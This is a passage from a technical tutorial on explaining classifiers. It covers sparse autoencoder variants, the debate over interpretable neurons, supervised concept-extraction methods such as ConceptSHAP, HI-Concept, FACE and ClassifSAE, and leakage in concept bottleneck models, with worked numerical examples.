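The TopK method limits the number of active latents directly by keeping the k largest encoder outputs and setting the rest to zero. In the example with three directions, if each encoder row equals its direction and the offsets are zero, the activation (1.2, 1.6) gives the outputs 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Without selection, the decoder would add all three contributions and return (2.4, 3.2), twice the original activation. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the output 2, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly.

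The activation (1, 0.2) gives the outputs 1, 0.2 and 0.76. If only one latent can be active, the SAE keeps d₁ and reconstructs the activation as (1, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0.2). This removes only about 4% of the activation's squared length, but the loss could still affect the classifier. If a class score weights the first entry by 1 and the second by 10, the lost 0.2 would have contributed 2 to the score, while the retained first entry contributes 1. Conversely, as Le Bail and colleagues point out, later layers may not use some of what an SAE uses its latents to reconstruct.

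According to Le Bail and colleagues, TopK reconstructs activations considerably better than the L1 penalty at the same sparsity and leaves fewer latents unused. It also avoids the shrinkage in the earlier example because it does not penalise large amounts. Its drawback is that every input gets the same number of latents, so a two-line match report gets as many as a long article about a football club's stock market listing.

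BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. With 100 articles and an average of 10 latents each, it keeps the 1,000 largest outputs in the whole batch. The match report might get 4 latents and the article about the listing 25. To explain a single article later, a researcher uses a fixed threshold estimated from training instead of ranking outputs across a batch.

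JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θ for each latent. An output above θ passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. With θ = 0.5, an output of 0.8 stays 0.8 and an output of 0.3 becomes 0. An ordinary ReLU could also remove the 0.3 by subtracting 0.5 first, but that would reduce the 0.8 to 0.3. JumpReLU is difficult to train because researchers want to penalise the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. They therefore use an approximate gradient near the threshold.

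### Dictionary size and training data

The *expansion factor* is the number of latents divided by the number of entries in the activation. DistilBERT's activations have 768 entries, so an expansion factor of 8 gives 6,144 latents. A larger dictionary has room for narrower concepts, such as "ice hockey results" and "tennis results" instead of "match results". There is no correct size, and Rocchi and colleagues warn that small changes in size or sparsity can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors.

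For image classifiers, researchers usually give the SAE one position of the image grid at a time, so the codes show where in the image a concept appears. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, so each image provides 49 activations. With an expansion factor of 8, the SAE has 16,384 latents. Its encoder and dictionary together have about 67 million weights, more than twice as many as ResNet-50.

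To find concepts that describe a whole text, a researcher needs only one activation per text from the classifier. For models like BERT, Le Bail and colleagues use the vector of the special marker at the start of the text. For models that generate text, they use the vector of the last token before the label. They train each SAE from scratch on the classification dataset, with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 sentences. SAEs for general language models need much larger and more varied datasets because they are meant to cover everything the model represents.

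A small dataset limits the useful size of the dictionary. With 10,000 sentences, 6,144 latents and 10 active latents per sentence, each latent is active for only about 16 sentences on average, and some will be active for none.

A *dead latent* is one that no longer responds to any input. It tends to stay dead because its output is zero, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. If d₂ were dead in the one-latent example, this loss would train it on the error (0, 0.2).

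Le Bail and colleagues also had the opposite problem, in which some latents responded to a very large share of the dataset and were strongly correlated with each other. A latent that is active for almost every article does little to explain why one article is about sports and another about business. The researchers added a training term that limits the share of inputs for which each latent can be active. Their method, ClassifSAE, also trains part of the code to predict the classifier's decisions, a form of supervision that the next section covers.

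### Giving the latents names

A trained SAE produces numbered latents. To name latent 412 of the news classifier, for example, a researcher computes the codes of many articles, sorts the articles by z₄₁₂ and reads the top ones. If the top ten all report final scores, "match results" is a reasonable first name. For an image classifier, the researcher can also crop each image to the positions where the latent is strongest, which helps distinguish "wheel" from "car".

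The examples that activate a latent most strongly can make it look narrower than it is. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic but also weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who reads only the top ten passages would miss the weaker responses. It helps to look at examples from the whole range of activation and at inputs that do not activate the latent.

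Reading examples by hand to label thousands of latents is slow, so researchers often use a language model instead. The model receives the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description of what they share. A second model can then test the description by using it to predict how active the latent will be on new passages. If the predictions are poor, the description is wrong or incomplete.

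*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports several such tests on descriptions of single neurons, and the same tests would work for latents. AI agents wrote the descriptions by experimenting on the network. A judge model that saw only a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation word by word. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after switching the neuron off. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

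For images, a vocabulary and a model such as CLIP can replace the written description. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where an image lies close to texts that describe it. If the SAE was trained on CLIP's image vectors, a researcher can compare each dictionary direction with the vectors of thousands of words and choose the word with the highest cosine similarity. Suppose a latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the words "stadium" and "bank" have the vectors (0.5, 0.87) and (1, 0). The similarities are about 0.99 and 0.60, so the researcher names the latent "stadium".

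Directions in other classifiers, such as ResNet-50, lie in a different space from CLIP's word vectors, so the two can't be compared. The researcher can instead run the images that activate the latent most through CLIP and find the word closest to them. Both methods take little compute, but they always return a name, even when no word in the vocabulary fits.

None of these procedures guarantees a correct label. Rocchi and colleagues note that even random dictionaries can get automatic interpretability scores similar to those of trained ones.

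### Is a dictionary needed at all?

SAEs became popular because most researchers believed that single neurons lacked clear meanings, which gave them a reason to train a second network to find other directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are the wrong unit for human understanding because many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Its best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata recalls two results from that year that seemed to confirm this view. In the small language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

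In 2026 several groups challenged this view. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons in language models give descriptions as sparse as those of SAEs. In October, Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the original evidence. In his reading, the cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

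Cammarata found almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, easy to interpret. He attributes this to flaws in the architecture that made late layers learn badly, and says weak interpretability tools made the problem worse. When he used later improvements to the architecture and kept the size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. They did not pack unrelated concepts into one neuron, contrary to what the superposition hypothesis predicts.

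Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative values count separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These numbers come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as "one thing". He attributes many odd mixtures of functions to gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

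Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responded both to a question about password-cracking software and to an unrelated question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promoted the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still have different roles at different times, so this result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have only one meaning.

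Critics doubt that this changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several replies to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

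A more specific objection is that a reader would have to examine too many neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so a single token needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. Nobody could read an explanation that long, even if every neuron had a perfect name. An SAE code with a few dozen active latents would be much shorter, but it would leave more out.

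Whether a classifier's activation needs a dictionary also depends on which part of the network it comes from. The findings about language models concern the neurons inside a transformer's MLP blocks, which do part of the computation in each layer. In a text classifier, researchers usually explain an activation from the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that networks probably do compress many concepts into the residual stream with nearly perpendicular directions, because space is scarcer there. She doesn't expect the same in the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, MLP neurons can be readable even though a text classifier's residual stream activation still needs a dictionary.

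An engineer with a modern image classifier could reasonably examine the neurons of its last layer before training an SAE, because they need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. They are a weaker choice for detecting a concept that already has labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in language models as detectors of harmful text without any training. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

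## How can supervision shape a learned code?

An autoencoder that minimises only reconstruction error keeps whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not it affects the class. Suppose the news classifier's activations had two entries, the first rising with an article's length and the second with its sports content. If the entries vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1, the best one-direction dictionary describes length and captures 90% of the variance. But if the later layers h depend only on the second entry, every reconstructed activation gets the same class scores.

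In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in ResNet-34. They took images that the network classified correctly, rebuilt their activations with CRAFT (the non-negative factorisation from the previous section), and ran the results through the rest of the network. For the class "train", only 40% of the images kept the right label.

Several methods therefore add a second signal to the training loss, such as the classifier's output or a set of labels.

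### Recovering the predictions

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, trained concepts to recover the class instead of the activation. Later papers call their method ConceptSHAP. It takes the dot product of the activation with each concept direction and sets small values to zero, which gives the code z. A small network r turns the code back into an activation, and the classifier's own later layers h compute the class probabilities. Training adjusts the directions and r to maximise

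log h_y(r(z)) + λ₁ × (closeness to nearest examples) − λ₂ × (similarity between concepts)

where h_y is the probability of the correct class. The second term pulls each direction towards the image patches or phrases nearest to it, so that a person has consistent examples to look at. The third keeps the directions apart. Because h stays fixed, the result depends on the classifier under study, and only a small network needs training.

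The *completeness score* is the accuracy reached from the concepts divided by the accuracy of the classifier, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts scored 0.97. With chance at 50%, predictions from the concepts were correct for about 89% of reviews. The score uses the true labels, so it doesn't show whether the concepts reproduce the classifier's mistakes. Later studies usually report *recovery accuracy* instead, the share of inputs whose predicted class stays the same when the rebuilt activation replaces the original.

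Yeh and colleagues then divide the completeness score η among the concepts with Shapley values, a method from game theory:

s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S of the m concepts that leave out concept i. The formula averages what concept i adds over every possible order of adding the concepts. Suppose concept A alone scores 0.6, concept B alone scores 0.5, and both together score 0.9. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. The two values add up to 0.9, the score of both concepts together. A concept that never adds anything gets a value of 0.

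These values measure what a concept contributes to the set, which can differ from how strongly it pushes the output. In the film-review classifier, a concept with words like "worst" and "awful" had a value of 0.28, and one with "not" and "even" had 0.31. Yet adding five typical phrases of the first concept to reviews lowered the average positive score from 0.52 to 0.10, while phrases of the second lowered it only to 0.36. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept detects mildly negative reviews that the first one misses. (The values of the four concepts should add up to 0.97, but the published ones add up to 0.90.)

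They also tested the method on artificial images with 15 shapes, five of which determined the labels. People who looked at the nearest examples of each concept identified all five shapes with this method, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component analysis and 3.0 for a version of ACE. Only eight people judged each method, but the researchers knew the right answer, which is rare in this field.

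### Rewarding concepts that change the output

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) found in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* that removing a ConceptSHAP concept often had almost no effect. In a BERT classifier of film reviews, removal changed recovery accuracy by an average of 0.06 percentage points. They compare such concepts to ice cream sales, which rise with sunburn because hot weather increases both. An activation can likewise contain information that correlates with the class without influencing the decision.

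Their method, HI-Concept, keeps ConceptSHAP's regularisation and trains the code to match the classifier's predicted probabilities. It also adds a term for rebuilding the activation and a causal term:

L_causal = −Σ |h(r(z)) − h(r(z without concept i))|

The sum runs over training inputs and over the concepts chosen for removal. Because of the minus sign, a larger change in the output lowers the loss.

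On a BERT classifier for AG News, a dataset with the classes World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, removing a concept changed recovery accuracy by an average of 10.5 percentage points with the causal term and 3.0 without it. Recovery accuracy before removal stayed at 99.9%. Without the term for matching predictions, the average change rose to 17.4 points, but recovery accuracy fell to 68%. A large effect is therefore weak evidence about the classifier unless the code also reproduces its decisions.

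Even with good recovery, the size of the effect depends partly on how the code divides the evidence. Suppose an article contains five units of evidence for Sports, and the classifier chooses Sports whenever there are more than three. If one latent carries all five units, removing it changes the label. If five latents carry one unit each, removing any one leaves four, and the label stays the same. Both codes rebuild the same activation, but HI-Concept's training favours the first. Zhao and colleagues recommend using its concepts as an aid, not as ground truth.

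Four people picked up to three words that they thought caused the predicted label in each of 100 news articles. HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. This shows that its concepts match the words people expect to matter, which may not be the words the classifier uses.

### Matching the whole output

FACE adds a penalty to non-negative factorisation for changing the classifier's output:

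minimise ½‖A − ZD‖² + λ KL(p‖q)

The vector p contains the class probabilities for the original activation, and q contains those for the rebuilt one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k), is zero when p and q are identical. If p is (0.9, 0.1) and q is (0.6, 0.4), the predicted class is the same, but the divergence is 0.23. The penalty can detect a loss of confidence that recovery accuracy would miss.

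It also comes with a guarantee, known as Pinsker's inequality:

Σ |p_k − q_k| ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q))

In the example, the probabilities differ by a total of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is below the bound of 0.67. A small reconstruction error gives no comparable guarantee, because the later layers can amplify it.

The guarantee is stronger when less divergence remains after training. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, FACE reached a divergence of 0.22, which still allows a total difference of up to 0.66. CRAFT was not much worse at 0.24. FACE helped more with a four-class classifier of face photographs, where it reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.02. The bound also covers only the output, so two dictionaries with quite different concepts could satisfy it equally well.

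Bhusal and colleagues therefore also removed the concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. FACE scored 0.89 for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, compared with 0.75 for CRAFT, with a higher score meaning a faster fall. Very large values of the penalty weight λ made the concepts less faithful on ImageNet and on COCO, another image dataset.

The concepts can also become less intuitive. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features. This is useful to know if the classifier relies on faces. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts as well as CRAFT's.

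### Tying latents to classes or chosen concepts

A researcher can also use labels to decide in advance what some latents should represent. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE alongside a table of affinities, from 0 to 1, between each latent and each class. A fixed budget, equal to 40 classes per latent on average, prevents the table from linking every latent to every class. An image's agreement score for a class is roughly the share of its active latents that the table links to that class. If an image of a Siamese cat has 380 active latents and the table links 300 of them to "Siamese cat", the score for that class is 0.79. Training adjusts both the table and the encoder to raise the correct class's score relative to the others.

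One test of ClasSAE used image vectors from CLIP and the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table agreed well with affinities estimated separately from new images (average cosine similarity 0.82). With randomly shuffled labels the agreement was 0.02, so the method does not find class structure where there is none. But supervision made reconstruction worse. ClasSAE explained 93.4% of the variance in the vectors, compared with 97.3% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 97.7% for ClasSAE with shuffled labels. The loss therefore comes from the class information and not from ClasSAE's added components.

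*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves latents for concepts the user names, such as "beard". A vision-language model labels whether each concept is present in an image, and a segmentation model marks where it is. The reserved latents learn to predict both from the activation, so each works much like a linear probe with a location map. A decoder then learns to rebuild the activation from their outputs. Finally, 36 free latents learn to rebuild the remainder without labels, leaving room for concepts the user did not list.

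A researcher can also use the decoder to edit a concept and pass the new activation to the classifier. Ding and colleagues did this with a classifier that labels face photographs as male or female. For men it had mislabelled as women, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, which corrected many of the errors. This shows that the edited activations influence the classifier, but it is weaker evidence that a missing beard caused the errors, because the decoder may have learned to add other male features along with beards. Ding and colleagues also warn that faulty labels from the two helper models could impose a wrong interpretation on the classifier.

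### ClassifSAE

ClassifSAE, the method of Le Bail and colleagues, starts from a TopK SAE and sets aside part of its code, z_class, for concepts relevant to the classification. A second classifier, a single linear layer, takes only z_class as input and learns to predict the label that the original classifier gave. Since it can't use the other latents, training moves information about the decision into z_class and leaves the rest of the code to help with reconstruction.

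The activation-rate penalty deals with the overactive latents described in the previous section. Le Bail and colleagues set a target rate γ of 10%, so in a batch of 500 texts each latent can be active for 50 without a penalty. If a latent is active for 70 texts, the 20 weakest activations count towards the penalty:

L_sparse = Σ_j Σ |z_j|, summed over the texts outside latent j's top 50

The method penalizes extra activations instead of setting them to zero because a batch may contain many texts with the same concept. If a batch is full of football reports, for example, a football latent should be able to activate on all of them.

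The complete loss is

L = 0.01 × L_SAE + 1 × L_class + 0.01 × L_sparse

where L_SAE is the reconstruction loss with the auxiliary term for dead latents, and L_class is the cross-entropy between the simple classifier's prediction and the original classifier's label. After training, the researchers keep only z_class and set every other latent to zero.

In tests on one classifier, removing a concept changed the output more when the simple classifier was trained jointly with the SAE. The activation-rate penalty mainly made the texts that share a concept more similar to each other. Using both additions gave the best balance.

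ClassifSAE also trains quickly because it never runs the original classifier's later layers. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it trained on AG News in 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept.

### The benchmark

Le Bail and colleagues compared the methods on seven language-model classifiers, ranging from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama (8 billion). The four datasets covered news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. Each method had to produce 20 concepts. They chose the plain SAE's latents afterwards with a logistic probe.

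Recovery accuracy measures whether the 20 concepts preserve the classifier's decisions. The *flip rate* is the share of labels that change when a concept is set to zero, counting only texts in which that concept is active. If a concept is active in 5% of texts and setting it to zero changes the label in 40% of those, its flip rate is 40%. Averaged over all texts, the rate would be 2%.

*ConceptSim* measures whether the texts that activate a concept have similar meanings. A clustering step separates clearly active texts from the rest, and a sentence encoder turns each active text into a vector. The score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors, standardised for each dataset because some datasets are more uniform than others. A value of 0.45 means that two texts that activate the same concept are 0.45 standard deviations more similar than an average pair.

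The results below are averages over the four datasets:

| Classifier | Method | Recovery accuracy | Flip rate | ConceptSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 |
| BERT | HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 |
| BERT | Plain SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 |
| BERT | ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | ConceptSHAP | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| Llama 8B | HI-Concept | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 |
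| Llama 8B | Plain SAE | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| Llama 8B | ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 |

On BERT, removing a HI-Concept concept changed the label three times as often as removing a ClassifSAE concept, but ClassifSAE's concepts were much more coherent. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods trade causal influence against interpretability. The best support for this is that HI-Concept had a lower ConceptSim on all seven classifiers than ConceptSHAP, which shares most of its design.

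The trade-off did not hold on Llama, where ClassifSAE beat HI-Concept on both flip rate and ConceptSim. Llama was the only classifier on which ClassifSAE had the higher flip rate. On BERT, supervision raised the SAE's flip rate from 2.0% to 9.9%, while on Llama it hardly changed the flip rate but improved recovery accuracy and ConceptSim a lot.

The averages cover datasets with very different results. HI-Concept's flip rate on BERT was 53% for news topics but only 1.7% for offensive tweets. Each result comes from a single training run, so small gaps such as the one between 17.6% and 16.0% mean little.

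A more basic limit of ConceptSim is that no human judged the concepts. Le Bail and colleagues avoided human raters because their judgements are hard to reproduce, and avoided language-model judges because their answers depend on the prompt. They cite earlier work in which a similar measure agreed well with human ratings. But sentence encoders are good at detecting shared topics, so a concept such as "quotes a speaker" could be obvious to a reader and still score low, because quotes can be about football, banks or elections.

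### The class or the classifier's reasons?

A code trained to predict the class may describe the class instead of the reasons for the decision. In the extreme case, a code for the news classifier could have just four latents, one per class. Saying that an article is classified as Sports because the Sports latent is active would not explain the decision, but the code would still score well. Its recovery accuracy would be high, and removing the active latent would usually change the label. ConceptSim would also be fairly good, since two sports articles resemble each other more than two random articles do.

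HI-Concept comes close to this in practice. Zhao and colleagues report that most of its concepts near the output correspond to one class each, and that the effects are usually largest when the number of concepts is close to the number of classes. ClassifSAE's loss also weights label prediction 100 times as heavily as reconstruction.

How serious the problem is depends on the labels and on whether training uses the classifier's later layers:

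| Method | Supervision | Runs the classifier's later layers in training? |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | True class labels | Yes |
| HI-Concept | Classifier's probabilities | Yes |
| FACE | Classifier's probabilities | Yes |
| ClasSAE | True class labels | No |
| Concept-SAE | Concept labels and locations | No |
| ClassifSAE | Classifier's predicted labels | No |

True and predicted labels differ only when the classifier is wrong, but those mistakes are often what most needs explaining. If the classifier puts a sports article under World, a code trained on true labels may learn what makes the article about sports instead of why the classifier chose World. ClasSAE's experiments are even further removed from a classifier's decisions because CLIP did not produce the ImageNet labels. The experiments show how the classes are arranged in CLIP's vectors, but they don't explain why any classifier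 chose a particular class.

Even with predicted labels, a concept can be a good clue to the classifier's decision without being a reason for it. In the three-number example from the first section, the Sports score ignored the entry for "mentions a company". If sports articles rarely mention companies, ClassifSAE's simple classifier could still use that entry to predict the label. Le Bail and colleagues can detect this in the benchmark. There they do pass the edited activations through the original later layers, so removing such a concept would leave the label unchanged.

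Earlier layers might give more informative concepts, since activations near the output are already organised by class. Zhao and colleagues found that BERT's earlier layers had more concepts that spanned classes, including some that covered only nouns or adjectives. But for ClassifSAE, recovery accuracy was generally lower at earlier layers.

There is some evidence that ClassifSAE finds more than the class labels. Within the Sci/Tech class, it separated technology companies from cybersecurity and spam. Its concepts may also explain why a one-billion-parameter Pythia model misclassified a report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as World. Three concepts were active, two associated with Sports and one with World. The World concept responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", a news agency tag that often appears in world news. Deleting the tag and rerunning the classifier would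 test whether it caused the error.

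## What changes when concepts become a layer of the classifier?

A classifier computes its decision from the full activation, so a code can predict the decision without containing the reason for it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids this problem because it computes its decision from its concept scores alone.

### A row of probes and a linear classifier

For an activation a, a simple CBM with m concepts computes

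ĉ_j = σ(w_j · a + b_j) for each concept j

s_k = v_k1 ĉ_1 + … + v_km ĉ_m + d_k for each class k

The first line is the logistic probe from the second section, repeated for every concept. The second line is a linear classifier in which each term is the amount one concept adds to a class score. Suppose a bird classifier gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 and "red belly" a score of 0.2, and the weights for the class "crow" are 3 and −2. With no offset, the score for "crow" is 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3.

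Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary networks into CBMs by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept. They used a concept loss, which compares ĉ with human labels c, and a class loss, which compares the predicted class with the true one. They tried three training schemes:

- *Independent:* the concept predictor learns from the concept labels, and the class predictor learns from the true concepts c. It receives the predicted scores ĉ only at test time.
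- *Sequential:* the concept predictor learns first, and the class predictor then learns from its scores ĉ.
- *Joint:* both learn together by minimising L_class + λ L_concept.

All three schemes also fine-tuned the earlier layers, so the network could learn concepts it had not represented before, whereas a probe can only find concepts the network already represents.

The researchers tested the schemes on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour, and on 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts. The X-ray models predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

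| Model | Wrong bird species | Typical error in X-ray grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy for the bird classifier but not for the X-ray classifier. Radiologists use the same clinical concepts to assign the grade, so the concept list left out little that was relevant to the grade.

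Later versions don't need a label for every concept on every training image. Post-hoc CBMs train the concept layer on a frozen network, for example with concept activation vectors. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-hoc CBMs typically need a residual connection to reach competitive accuracy. This connection is a second path from the activation to the class, so part of the decision again bypasses the concepts.

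Label-free CBMs ask a language model for relevant concepts and use CLIP to detect them. The language model may suggest concepts that no image can show. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports suggestions such as "warm to the touch" for photographs of skin lesions.

### Correcting a concept score

Someone who notices a wrong concept score can replace it and recompute the decision. If the bird in the example does have a red belly, changing the red-belly score from 0.2 to 1 lowers the score for "crow" from 2.3 to 0.7. Editing the output of a linear probe on an ordinary network doesn't change the decision, because the later layers never use that output.

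Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by filling in the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved bird classification, but the simulation assumed that people never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

The independent CBM benefited most from corrections because its class predictor had learned from true concept values. On the X-rays, it was slightly worse than the other CBMs before any correction and better once all ten concepts were correct. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, however, replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error, so the class predictor must have been using something in those scores besides the concepts.

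### How a concept score can encode the class

This problem is called leakage. Suppose a joint CBM has to distinguish crows from ravens and has only one concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true concept is useless for this task. But if the concept predictor gives crows 0.9 and ravens 0.7, the class predictor can tell them apart:

probability of crow = σ(10ĉ − 8)

This gives 0.73 for crows and 0.27 for ravens. The classifier puts every bird in the right class, and every wing score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%.

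The joint loss is lower when the two birds get different wing scores. With λ = 1 and equal numbers of both birds, the class loss averages 0.31 and the concept loss 0.23, for a total of 0.54. If both birds had a perfect wing score of 1, the concept loss would be zero, but the class predictor could do no better than chance, and the class loss would be 0.69. A larger λ increases the penalty for a wide gap between the scores, but a class predictor with larger weights could still separate 0.98 from 0.99.

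Now suppose a person corrects the raven's wing score from 0.7 to 1, since its wings really are black. The probability of "crow" rises to σ(2) = 0.88, so the correct edit makes the classifier label the raven a crow.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found evidence of leakage in trained models. A joint CBM made far fewer errors than a predictor that received the true concepts, which suggests that the CBM's scores contained information beyond those concepts.

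Leakage often makes up for an incomplete list of concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept describes. The model may therefore encode information about spread in a score such as "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change that information too.

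### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I(c; y), which says how much knowing c reduces uncertainty about the class y. Their *concepts-task leakage* (CTL) for concept j is

CTL_j = max(0, [I(ĉ_j; y) − I(c_j; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, H(y) is 1 bit. The true wing colour provides 0 bits about the species and the predicted score provides 1, so CTL has its maximum value of 1. A second measure, *interconcept leakage*, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts.

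High accuracy does not rule out the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint CBMs on synthetic images of shapes, and both predicted the concepts and classes perfectly. When all the concept scores were replaced with the true values, one model lost no accuracy, but the other scored 67 percentage points below what its class predictor could have reached if trained on true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

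CTL can still understate leakage because it subtracts one total from another. If a score loses some information about wing colour but gains as much about the species, its CTL could be zero. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead estimates I(y; ĉ | c), the information the scores add about the class once the true concepts are known, which would include that gain.

The surest way to prevent leakage is to use a *hard* CBM, which rounds each score to 0 or 1 and trains the two parts independently. Crows and ravens then both get a wing score of 1, so the score leaks nothing. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in such models. However, hard CBMs are less accurate. On CUB, Galliamov and colleagues reached 64.4% with a hard independent CBM, 70.8% with a soft joint one and 91.9% with an unrestricted network.

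Galliamov and colleagues also tried penalizing the information that the concept scores retain about the image. They report substantially less leakage, and the accuracy of the soft joint CBM rose to 72.7%, still far below that of the unrestricted network.

Newer designs do not always leak less. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.05 for a basic CBM and 0.10 for concept embedding models, which replace each score with a vector and so have more room for extra information. ProbCBM, which predicts a probability distribution for each concept, had a CTL of 0.11. An energy-based model had a CTL near zero, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run.

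### Learned codes as the bottleneck

A sparse autoencoder can provide the concept layer without concept labels. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Discover-then-Name*, trained one on CLIP's image vectors and named each latent after the closest of 20,000 common English words. They then froze the autoencoder and, for each new task, trained only a linear classifier on its code, with an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, this classifier was 72.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the CLIP vectors.

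The named code also let Rao and colleagues correct the whole model at once. They trained a classifier on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. On test images without this pattern, it was right 82.8% of the time. Removing every concept that did not describe a bird raised this to 89.4%.

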